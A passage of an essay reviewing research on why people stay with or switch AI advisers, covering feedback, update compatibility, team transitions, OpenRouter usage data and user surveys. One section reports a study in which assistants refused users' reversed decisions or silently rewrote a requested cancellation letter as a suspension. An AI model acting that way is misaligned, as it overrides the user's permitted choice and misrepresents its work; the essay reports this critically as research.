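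Chu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which early errors had a lasting effect on reliance, but later errors reduced it only temporarily. If this holds over longer periods, a new adviser is at a disadvantage, because its first mistakes come while the user is still forming an opinion and do more damage than the same mistakes by a long-standing adviser. A company could reduce this disadvantage by showing staff a representative sample of the new adviser's successes and failures before they start using it.

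### How much feedback changes

Most research on human-AI teams has left out outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 74 studies and found that only 10 had given any participants such feedback. Unlike the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Jaquiery and Yeung, none of the 74 had varied feedback experimentally. Measured against the better of the person or the AI alone, teams tended to perform better in the studies with feedback than in those without it, but the evidence was tentative.

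The difference was clearest when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about the same amount, though that estimate is much less certain. These results come from different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. But the pattern fits the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which 42% of people adopted the AI's answer after a conversation and only 17% after a one-line hint. Explanations make advice more convincing, and without feedback people have trouble telling whether the advice is good.

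People can learn to correct for an adviser's misleading confidence when they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were right and learned at once whether they had judged correctly. They improved even when the AI was less accurate at higher confidence ratings. Seeing errors may also affect whether people return to an adviser. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people's trust and their judgments about using an expert adviser again depended more on the adviser's visible errors than on how an AI assistant had intervened. The study did not record whether people left an adviser they had depended on.

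### From not noticing to not leaving

Missing feedback could explain much of why users keep their advisers, without status quo bias or choice-supportive bias. If a user cannot tell an 85% accurate adviser from an 80% accurate one, she has no evidence that switching would help, and even a small switching cost makes it sensible to stay. This explanation is stronger in lending, where feedback is slow, than in the analyst's work, though the analyst gets quick feedback only on the adviser she uses.

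But a lack of feedback does not by itself favor the current adviser. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues readily trusted an AI they had only just started using, so a user without feedback might be about as satisfied with a new adviser as with the old one. If switching is free and most people still stay, they must have some other reason, such as habit, bias or the old adviser's tendency to agree with them. Users can also learn about quality from published tests or from colleagues. If they have good evidence that another adviser would do better on their own work and still stay, a lack of feedback does not explain their choice.

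To measure how much missing feedback matters, a company could run both advisers on past cases with known outcomes, show the results to a random half of its staff, and let everyone switch. The difference in switching between the halves would show how often people kept their adviser because they didn't know which was better. Those who saw the results and kept the worse adviser would have another reason, which might be the effort of learning where a new adviser fails.

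## Experiments on team performance when a partner changes

Learning where a new adviser fails takes effort, and people make mistakes while they learn. Bansal and colleagues studied those mistakes with a game in which people worked on an assembly line with an AI system called Marvin. The players could not choose between advisers. Halfway through, the researchers updated Marvin and tracked the effect on the team's score.

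### How a better system can make the team worse

The researchers' game platform, CAJA, asks the player to decide whether each of a series of box-like objects is defective. Marvin, the AI adviser, recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press "compute", which represents doing the work oneself. Compute always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents. The right answers are random, so players can't get better at judging the objects. They can only learn to recognize the cases Marvin gets wrong, for example whenever the object is a blue square.

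Each player judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75. After that, its accuracy rose to 85% in three groups and stayed at 80% for the other players. In the first of the three groups, Marvin still made mistakes on the same kinds of object. In the second, the update was compatible, so it fixed some mistakes and added none. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. In the third, the update was incompatible, and Marvin failed on some objects that it used to get right. The compatible update raised the team's score, but the incompatible update lowered it below the score of players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

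The pay rates help explain this. The table shows what a player would earn per 100 objects if the mistakes before and after the incompatible update did not overlap.

| What the player does | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Computes where the old Marvin failed, accepts the rest | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
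| Computes exactly where the current Marvin fails | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a careful player loses almost all her earnings until she learns when Marvin now makes mistakes, while a player who never checks Marvin's advice benefits immediately. People who know an adviser well therefore have the most to lose when its errors change.

The table also shows that players had little chance to benefit from the update. A player who relearned instantly would gain only 15 cents over the last 75 objects. Each object she judged with her old routine would cost her about 3 cents compared with the best she could now do, so the update would raise her earnings only if she relearned within about five objects. In a longer game, the incompatible update might have been worthwhile. On the other hand, players saw the result of each decision immediately, whereas most users of AI advisers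 would take longer to discover the new mistakes.

### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues write their compatibility score, the share of the old system's correct answers that an update keeps, as a formula. The old system is h₁, the update is h₂, and A is 1 if a system's answer to case x is right and 0 if it is wrong:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

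Suppose a bank's old system is right on loan applications 1 to 8 and wrong on 9 and 10. Two possible updates are each right on nine of the ten. Update A is still wrong on application 10, but it keeps all eight of the old system's correct answers, so it scores 8/8, or 1. Update B is wrong only on application 3, which the old system got right, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. A loan officer who has learned to check applications like 9 and 10 herself makes no mistakes with the old system or update A, but she makes one with update B.

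The score can look reassuring when both systems are very accurate, because they must then be right on many of the same cases. The analyst's two advisers were right on 900 and 940 of 1,000 orders, so they shared at least 840 correct answers, and the score could not fall below 93%. The actual score of about 96% was in the lower half of the possible range, and the new adviser made mistakes on 40 orders that the old one got right. A developer should therefore report the number of new mistakes alongside the score.

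Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, then averaged the results over 500 runs. The table shows the chance that each model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who will default, above a random negative one. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

| Prediction | Type of model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility score |
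|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new model performed better overall, but each failed on at least 24% of the cases the old model had gotten right. The new models were trained on 25 times as much data, so a smaller update might cause fewer new errors in the cases that users rely on.

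Ordinary training causes this problem because it ignores the old model. It minimizes a loss, L, which for each case is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

D = the new model's loss on cases that the old model got right

L_c = L + λ × D

The developer chooses λ, and at λ = 1, every case that the old model got right counts double. Suppose updates A and B each give the right answer a 90% probability on the nine applications that update gets right and 20% on the one it gets wrong. Both have an ordinary loss of 2.56. The penalty raises this to 3.40 for A and 4.90 for B, so training now favors A.

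The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, but this also trains it to reproduce the old model's mistakes. A stricter version imitates the old model only where it was right. In their tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with very little loss of accuracy, but further gains required larger losses.

This method helps most when the same developer makes both versions. A company moving to another supplier can't expect the new supplier to train its model to be right wherever a rival's model was right. The company can still calculate the score by running both advisers on its past cases, which would show where its staff need to change their habits.

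No published experiment appears to have repeated the CAJA test with people whose language model changed partway through, though users' complaints about GPT-5 suggest it would be worthwhile. The score would need adapting because a language model's answer is often partly right. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so researchers would need several answers from each version to separate the effect of the update from chance.

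### When an AI replaces a human teammate

A video-game experiment gives a better idea of how long a transition loss can last, though it concerned a change from a human to an AI teammate. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reports an experiment in which 110 two-person teams had one minute per round to collect ingredients for recipes. Each team shared a screen with another team and had to avoid colliding with it. After six rounds, an AI player built into the game replaced one member of some teams, and everyone played six more rounds. Kogut described the results to *Harvard Business Review*.

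On its own, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people beat it. But in the first round after the change, teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept their original members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. In total, the teams with an AI member lost about a quarter of one round's output, or roughly three ingredients.

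The teams with an AI member caught up with the unchanged teams' output but never exceeded it, so they did not make up for what they had lost. If the AI's individual advantage had then carried over in full, their output would have risen about 9% above the unchanged teams' output, and they would have made up the loss in three more rounds. The game ended too soon to show whether this would have happened.

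All-human teams that played beside a changed team also did worse in the first round after the change. Kogut said that their losses contributed as much to the overall fall as those of the teams that received the AI. Measuring only the teams with the AI would have missed about half of the initial loss. The same could happen in an office if one department's new adviser changes the timing or format of work that another department depends on.

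Any new teammate can disrupt a team, so the researchers needed a comparison with new human players. *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) describes a design in which a third of the teams would receive an AI, a third a new human player, and a third no new member. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that only the AI's arrival also disrupted the neighboring team, which suggests that the AI had an effect beyond ordinary disruption. But the 8% figure compares teams that received an AI with unchanged teams, so it combines the effect of getting any new partner with the effect of that partner being an AI. People who move from one AI adviser to another are already used to AI, so their performance might fall less.

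The plan also included a test of whether changing partners is more disruptive after a settled partnership. Some players would keep the same partner for the first six rounds, while others would change partners every round. Perkowski and colleagues expected players with a regular partner to rely more on unspoken routines, which would be harder for an AI to fit into. This part of the design most resembles a user's long experience with one adviser, but the main results the researchers later emphasized concern skill.

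According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, performance fell significantly in teams of low and medium skill but not in highly skilled teams. Kogut said the most skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients with the AI, and he advises companies to introduce AI teammates to their most skilled workers first. This is compatible with the CAJA result, where the players who knew Marvin best had the most to lose, because skill at a task may help someone adapt to any partner, while detailed knowledge of one partner's mistakes is useful only as long as those mistakes stay the same.

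An earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* also reports that after the AI joined, people trusted their team less and put in less effort, and coordination failures increased. Although the whole team earned a bonus for doing well, 84% of people preferred to play with their human teammates. Some of the fall in performance may therefore have come from lower motivation rather than the time needed to learn how the AI played.

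That reaction may not apply to language models, which can discuss the work. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas. Individuals with an AI system did as well as two-person teams without one, and people using the AI also reported more positive emotions. Nobody's partner changed midway, so the experiment did not measure a transition loss.

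### Making the transition shorter

If people perform worse with a new partner because they don't know how it behaves, telling them in advance should help. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested this with 60 people in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each person flew one aircraft, and an AI agent that followed fixed rules flew another. The team earned points for identifying targets and their weapons, but an aircraft had to risk damage to identify a weapon. The agent's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to let the agent take most of that risk.

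Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 received only basic instructions. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each. The groups that had read the description or practiced were quicker to send the agent after the weapons. The differences were largest in the first two rounds, and then the group with only basic instructions began to catch up.

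Preparation made little difference to average scores. The group with basic instructions averaged 1,275 points, the readers 1,287 and those who had practiced 1,295. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of less than about 200 points, so it does not rule out a useful benefit.

People who had read about the agent understood more about how it worked, but eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use the information. Many then played too safely by leaving all the risky work to the agent, which could not finish it in time to earn the bonus for completing a round early. People who had practiced were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, because they had already seen it do so when no points were at stake, but they also reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written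 information, structured training and free experimentation.

Participants valued written information about how the agent chose where to go and what it did better or worse than they did, but most found its exact formulas too complicated to use. For the analyst, the most useful part of a new adviser's documentation might be one sentence on how its mistakes divide between domestic and overseas suppliers.

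Earlier experience may hinder this learning. Among people who had prepared, those with experience of AI averaged 1.45 out of 3 on a quiz about the agent, compared with 2.11 for those with none, though the groups were small. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced people had expectations that didn't fit this agent. A long-time user of another adviser could make the same mistake, but these participants had no previous partner whose habits they needed to unlearn.

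CAJA would be a good way to test how preparation affects players' performance when their adviser really changes. When the incompatible update arrives, researchers could tell half of the players which objects Marvin now gets wrong. If those players' scores did not fall, the transition loss would come almost entirely from missing information. If their scores still fell, old habits would be a more likely cause. Outside a game, even the developer may not be able to describe an adviser's mistakes so simply.

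### Do people prefer the partner they score best with?

Even after the transition, people may not want the partner that gives them the best results. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to work with an AI agent to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The goal was to get the highest team score, and the screen showed both individual and team scores. Participants played one round with each of two agents and said which they preferred. They did this once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15.

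The researchers built five agents. One, called Ignorant, pursued the most points for itself and ignored what the human was doing. The other four adjusted to the human in different ways. For example, Bottom-Feeder went after targets that the human was unlikely to chase.

When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. They chose Bottom-Feeder in 67% and an agent called Omit in 65%. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored about as well as Ignorant's, and people chose Ignorant only 23% of the time. Neither the human's nor the AI's score reliably predicted which agent a person would choose. People preferred agents that kept the two scores closer together and, when targets were scarce, agents that took fewer of the targets the person was already chasing.

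The preference did little harm to performance in this game, because Omit was popular and did nearly as well as Ignorant when targets were scarce. Mayer and colleagues take this as evidence that designers can make an agent more likable without sacrificing performance. But when the best-performing system leaves people with little to do, they may reject it even if they can see the scores. If a company introduces such a system and employees ask for the old one, they may still have noticed the improvement.

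Status quo bias does not explain these choices, since participants had played one round with each agent and neither was their current partner. The result may also apply less to AI advisers, because an adviser cannot take the decision away from the user. However, an adviser that is nearly always right could leave the user feeling that she contributes nothing.

### When history works against the user

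Keeping the same adviser also has drawbacks, and some may grow with use. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes direction but the AI assistant acts on what it learned about her in earlier exchanges. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where the assistant follows this earlier understanding instead of a current instruction, without the user's permission.

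Yang first collected 118 public reports of how assistants handled users' history and wishes. In one, a user asked for help with one more image, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images from earlier that day, pointed out that the user had already announced several final attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. These reports show that such behavior occurs but not how common it is.

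In a controlled test, six language models each held 45 ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After each conversation, the executive asked for a message that contradicted the position reached in it, such as an offer to give Alex the job back. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

| Model | Wrote the message | Messages with changes nobody requested |
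|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

Yang also gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages. The earlier conversation therefore caused most or all of the refusals. Some of the resistance seems reasonable, because the executive reversed course without giving a reason, and a human assistant might also have asked why. In 38 of its 41 failures to write the message, Claude asked for an explanation or suggested reconsidering instead of refusing outright. A real user might then have to send one extra reply.

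Changing the message without saying so is harder to defend. In another test, a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 contained an email that announced a pause or delay instead.

To see how such behavior affects people, Yang asked 360 Americans to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting the startup. After another investor pulled out most of its money, they decided to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and each participant saw one of several versions.

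When the assistant simply wrote the cancellation letter, 88% of participants sent it. When it first questioned or resisted the decision, between 47% and 60% sent one. Even asking permission to give an opinion lowered the share to 61%. Mentioning the earlier conversation made no reliable difference, so being questioned at all may have been enough to make people hesitate.

In the last version, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of canceling it, without pointing out the change. Of the 60 people who received this letter, 45 sent it, and seven sent a letter that canceled the investment. Eleven of the 45 said afterward that they still wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely than those with the obedient assistant to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. A user may therefore overlook such changes when deciding whether to keep her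 adviser.

Stored history usually gives people a reason to stay with an adviser, as it did for the man whose Gemini had a record of his love of birds. Yang's results suggest that it can also make staying less valuable. The user might avoid the problem by starting a new conversation instead of changing advisers, since the models without a history wrote every message about Alex. Changing advisers might not help if the user copies her old conversations into the new one. Yang tested long conversations, not memory that lasts from one session to the next, so a company concerned about this could first run its current adviser on the same requests with its memory on and off.

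## Usage records and surveys of AI assistant users

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. Usage records cover months or years, and some include millions of accounts over periods when new AI models came out. They show what people did but seldom why, and they don't show whether the model a person kept was worse for their work than the one they didn't choose. In surveys and interviews, researchers ask people for their reasons, but people may not know them.

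Some of the best records come from OpenRouter, the marketplace where customers can pick one of several hundred AI models for each request.

### When a better model appears

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and looked at three model releases. Use of each new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell over the same weeks, while use of models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. People who left the old Claude model therefore seem to have mostly moved to the new one rather than to another supplier.

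The other two releases came from Google, and neither visibly reduced the use of any rival. Fradkin takes this as a sign that the releases expanded the market. But total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold during those three months, so new customers could have hidden a rival's loss of many customers to Google. The figures also count tokens, not people, so one large app changing its model would look the same as thousands of individuals changing theirs.

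Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular despite costing more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scoring lower on a coding test (60%, compared with 73%). It was the most used model in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined. Programmers may have valued qualities that the test didn't measure, the apps may have worked better with Claude, or customers may have been loyal to the brand. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, so some customers may not have tried it yet.

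Other records show old versions remaining in use for longer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests to open models, which anyone can download and host, in the last three months of 2025. Among the 16 model families they compared, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models received 32% of requests and the newer V3.2 received 25%. Older versions of Alibaba's Qwen models also remained in use after newer ones came out.

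Li and colleagues warn that their data cannot prove that this is inertia. To prove it, they would have to follow the same customers from each release date to see who switched and when. A single snapshot can't even show whether the old version's share was falling. They also suggest that customers may have a sensible reason to stay. A company may have tested its software with the old version, adjusted its instructions to suit it and brought its costs under control, and it would have to do all of that again with a newer model.

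Customers of open models can also switch hosting companies while keeping the same model. Li and colleagues calculate that sending each request to a suitable host would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying directly from its developer. They did not check whether every host's answers were equally good, so a customer who switches would still need to test the results.

### How long people stay

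*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) follows individual OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. An appendix shows how many returned to a supplier or model within twelve weeks of first using it.

| Accounts | Came back within twelve weeks | Active in the twelfth week |
|---|---|---|
| New to one of five leading suppliers | 41% to 58% | 6% to 13% |
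| New to a model, with long experience of OpenRouter | 47% | 7% |
| New to a model, with less experience of OpenRouter | 40% | 4% |

DeepSeek kept the largest share of its new accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic kept the largest share from the sixth week on. By the twelfth week, 12.8% of Anthropic's new accounts were still active, twice the share for Meta.

These percentages look very low, partly because the last column counts only accounts that were active that week. Someone who used a model once every four weeks would have a one-in-four chance of being counted. The owner of an account that disappeared may have moved to a rival, but may also have finished a project or started buying directly from the supplier. The figures therefore measure how many people stopped using a model, which is only loosely related to how many changed advisers.

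The difference between experienced and other accounts does not show that long use of an adviser makes people keep it. Borri and colleagues counted an account as experienced if it had been on OpenRouter for at least 13 weeks and had used it regularly. This measures experience with the marketplace, and everyone in the comparison was new to the model. Frequent users are also more likely to appear in any given week.

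The same records could support a better test. Researchers could match accounts that had relied on one model for six months with equally active accounts that had relied on it for one month, then compare how many in each group switched when a rival released a better model. If fewer of the six-month accounts switched, that would be some of the first direct evidence on the question, although people who stay with a model for six months probably like it more to begin with.

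In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use and grouped customers by the month they started using a model. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and about 40% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the model in the fifth month. People who started in later months stopped sooner. These figures are much higher than Borri and colleagues' because they cover the most loyal groups of users of two popular models and include anyone who was active at any time in the month.

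Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, call this the "glass slipper" effect. In their account, a new model is sometimes the first to solve a customer's long-standing problem. The customer builds systems around it and then has little reason to switch. No group of customers stayed this way with two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and the researchers infer that neither model was the first to solve an important problem.

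This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not see what customers had asked the models, so they could not check whether anyone's problem had gone unsolved before. Early customers may stay longer because they follow the field closely and have more work for a new model to do. Timing also matters, because someone who started in May spent her first few months with one of the best models available, while someone who started in September could soon choose among newer ones. The later customers might have stayed just as long if they had had the same alternatives at the same stage.

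Some customers left DeepSeek's models and came back. Among people who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share who were active fell, then rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these customers tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited them better. If so, they made an informed choice, and it would be a mistake to count them as resisting change. They may also have returned because they had a new project like their earlier one.

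### Why OpenRouter customers may change more readily

OpenRouter removes several of the usual switching costs. A single connection works with every model, so a developer can often change models by editing one setting, without a new contract or bill. The developer's own software usually stores the conversation history and sends it with each request, so the history does not depend on one supplier. The developer still has to find out where the new model fails, and temporarily loses the discount for text that the old supplier had cached.

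OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Borri and colleagues say their data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users, and they estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Fradkin notes that much of the activity comes from apps for programming and for chatting with fictional characters, and that people who use ChatGPT's own app don't appear in the data. People who sign up for a marketplace with hundreds of models probably want to choose among them. By 2026, about half of the tokens came from requests in which a model used other software to carry out a task. In much of that work, no person reads each answer and gradually learns the model's weaknesses.

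Many OpenRouter customers settle on one model. In the latest month that Borri and colleagues examined, only 36% of applications used two or more models, and the typical application sent all of its work to one. Seven in ten accounts have used at least two suppliers, and the average account has used more than five models, but an account that switched suppliers once counts as having used two. Fradkin's finding that popular apps use a mix of models is weak evidence about individuals, because an app with thousands of users could show a mix even if each user always stuck with one model.

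### What market shares can hide

Figures for the wider market are even weaker evidence of who is switching. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT's share of users worldwide below 50% for the first time in March 2026 and at 46.4% by the end of May. That share could fall without anyone leaving ChatGPT. For example, if ChatGPT had 500 of 1,000 users and then attracted 57 of 200 new users, its share would drop from 50% to 46.4%. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all grew as the market expanded.

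A YouGov survey asked Americans who had recently used AI which tool they preferred. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose by 6.8 points, to 18.2%. Some people probably changed their preference, but newcomers who preferred Gemini could have produced part of the shift.

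### Why users trust Claude more than non-users do

In Zou's June 2026 survey of Americans, 58% named ChatGPT as the assistant they used for most of their tasks, 25% named Gemini and 7% named Claude. ChatGPT's lead was much smaller for any use in the past month (86%, compared with 77% for Gemini). Many people who use Gemini evidently still do most of their tasks with ChatGPT.

People also ranked the assistants by how much they trusted them. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it. This 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant. ChatGPT's was 24 points. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher.

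Zou attributes this trust to people's experience of using Claude. Experience could produce such a gap if people try Claude, find its answers reliable and trust it more. But Zou treats trust mainly as a question of which company will handle people's information responsibly, and people learn little about that by using an assistant. In the same survey, about 60% of people did not know whether their assistant's supplier trained its models on their conversations.

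Selection alone could produce the whole gap. About 43% of the people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of it, 560 of them trust it, and using it never changes anyone's opinion. If 327 of the people who trust it and 103 of the 440 who don't become users, then 76% of users and 41% of non-users will trust it, as in the survey. For this to happen, people who trust Claude need only be about two and a half times as likely to use it as those who don't, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

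People who picked Claude may also judge it generously because they picked it, which is known as choice-supportive bias. This would help explain why ChatGPT's users also trust it more than non-users do. It could explain why the gap is larger for Claude, since the bias seems to depend on people making their own choice. Many people start with ChatGPT because everyone else does, while choosing Claude is a more deliberate decision.

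The survey cannot separate these explanations because it questioned each person only once. Zou acknowledges that it cannot show whether use raises trust or trust leads to use, and suggests following people over time or having them try an assistant. If researchers gave Claude subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and measured everyone's trust before and after, selection could not explain a difference between the halves. The new users wouldn't have chosen Claude themselves, so most of any rise in their trust would have to come from experience. Comparing them with people who did choose Claude would roughly show how much choice adds.

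Microsoft Copilot allows an easier test for self-selection, because employers and schools provide most of its paid plans. If workers who received Copilot from an employer trust it much more than similar workers who did not, self-selection is less likely to explain the difference. An employer's decision could still affect trust in other ways, for example by making Copilot seem officially approved.

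### The first assistant people used

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 100 people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 for the 39 who had started with another assistant. The paper describes this as consistent with anchoring or a status quo effect, in which people judge later assistants against their first.

The gap could have a simpler explanation than bias toward people's first assistant. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users in the comparison said they had switched to it from another main assistant. At least 27 of the 39 latecomers had therefore not made such a switch, and many of them may use ChatGPT only as a backup for something they like better. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, and so would not have been asked to rate it. Both effects would widen the gap.

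The survey also found that most people who had switched came from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who had moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who had moved to Gemini. ChatGPT was the first assistant for most of its users, and people can only switch from an assistant they already use, so these figures don't mean that it is unusually bad at keeping people. To compare suppliers fairly, researchers would need to know what share of the people who mainly used each one left over the same period.

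ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek received almost identical satisfaction ratings, between 3.78 and 3.80. If those ratings reflect how useful the assistants are, many people who stay with any of the three lose little. Satisfaction is an imperfect guide, though, because people who don't find out whether an assistant's advice was right may be happy with one that is often wrong.

### Does using several assistants mean that switching is easy?

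*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that switching costs are negligible, largely because most of its respondents used several assistants. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums such as those on Reddit, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily, so using several assistants is probably less common among ordinary users. But the practice lowers one important switching cost. A person who already uses a second assistant every week knows roughly where it fails, so making it her main assistant should cause a smaller transition loss.

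YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses electronic receipts to track Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 people who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. People with both were about 40% more likely to cancel ChatGPT. They may have found it easier to leave because they already knew Claude, or they may have bought Claude because they were already unhappy with ChatGPT. Some may also have cancelled to save money, since they were paying for two services.

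Most of the people who paid for both kept ChatGPT for the full six months, so people often add an assistant without replacing the one they have. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, though only 7% of people used it as their main assistant overall. Someone who uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for everything else may find it hard to give up either.

Zou's results also suggest that the number of assistants a person uses is a poor measure of switching costs. People whose main assistant was Gemini rated switching costs lowest as a reason for their choice, at 2.9 out of 5, but only 38% of them deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, compared with 51% of people whose main assistant was Claude. Gemini's users may see no need for another assistant.

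*Beyond Benchmarks* reports how 69 people who paid for ChatGPT said they would respond to a 25% price rise. Of these, 43% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, only 20% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would stop using AI tools. These answers are hypothetical, but they also suggest that people don't see AI assistants as interchangeable. If they did, more of them would presumably switch to avoid a price rise.

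### Staying to avoid starting over

The ten people in *One Is Not Enough* kept a diary of their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. The researchers recruited only people who used at least two assistants, yet each participant had a main assistant for most work and used the others for checking or special tasks. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining their background to another didn't seem worth the trouble. One woman used ChatGPT for both emotional support and work reports because "it already knows what I mean".

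Three people gave a different reason for staying, which was that they blamed poor answers on their own instructions and rewrote them. One compared a dissatisfied user to a bad driver who complains about the car. Blaming the instructions can be sensible, because better ones often help, but it also makes a poor adviser harder to notice. Another of the three said he switches as soon as a new model scores higher on a coding benchmark he trusts, so he may react faster to published tests than to his own bad results. Three people also said that their first impressions of an assistant had lasted. *One Is Not Enough* studied ten people in their twenties, so it can show that these reasons exist but not how common they are.

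The man who valued Gemini's knowledge of his love of birds thought he could spend a whole day teaching Claude the same things. If a better assistant would save him five minutes a day, he would need 96 days to recover the time from an eight-hour day of teaching. He would be right to stay with Gemini if he expected to change assistants again within three months.

Switching assistants becomes harder with use. An assistant may store a user's instructions about style, facts about her job and family, and the history of her projects, which she would have to explain again to a new one. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this the "most potent lock-in mechanism so far created" and ranks it above the difficulty of moving a company's customer records. The ranking is a theoretical argument that no measurements support.

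An assistant's memory of a user can also make a short trial of a new assistant misleading. Suppose a user's old assistant answers 80 of every 100 requests satisfactorily, and the new one answers 75 before it has any information about her and 85 afterward. In a short trial, the new assistant would look worse by five answers per 100 requests, though it would eventually be better by five. She might reject it on what seems like good evidence, even if she had no status quo bias. In a fair trial, the new assistant would first receive the information the old one has.

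*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* adds that people usually cannot reconstruct their history with an AI system without the system's help. This makes the history harder to take elsewhere, because users may not remember everything they would need to pass on. The paper proposes that laws giving people the right to move and delete their data would reduce the resulting harms, but it does not test this.

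### How the import tools work

In March 2026, Anthropic and Google offered tools for importing a user's history from a rival assistant. *Trying Out Claude's Import Tool*, a blog post from 1 March 2026, quotes Anthropic as saying that memory was available on all paid plans. Anthropic now offers imports on free plans too.

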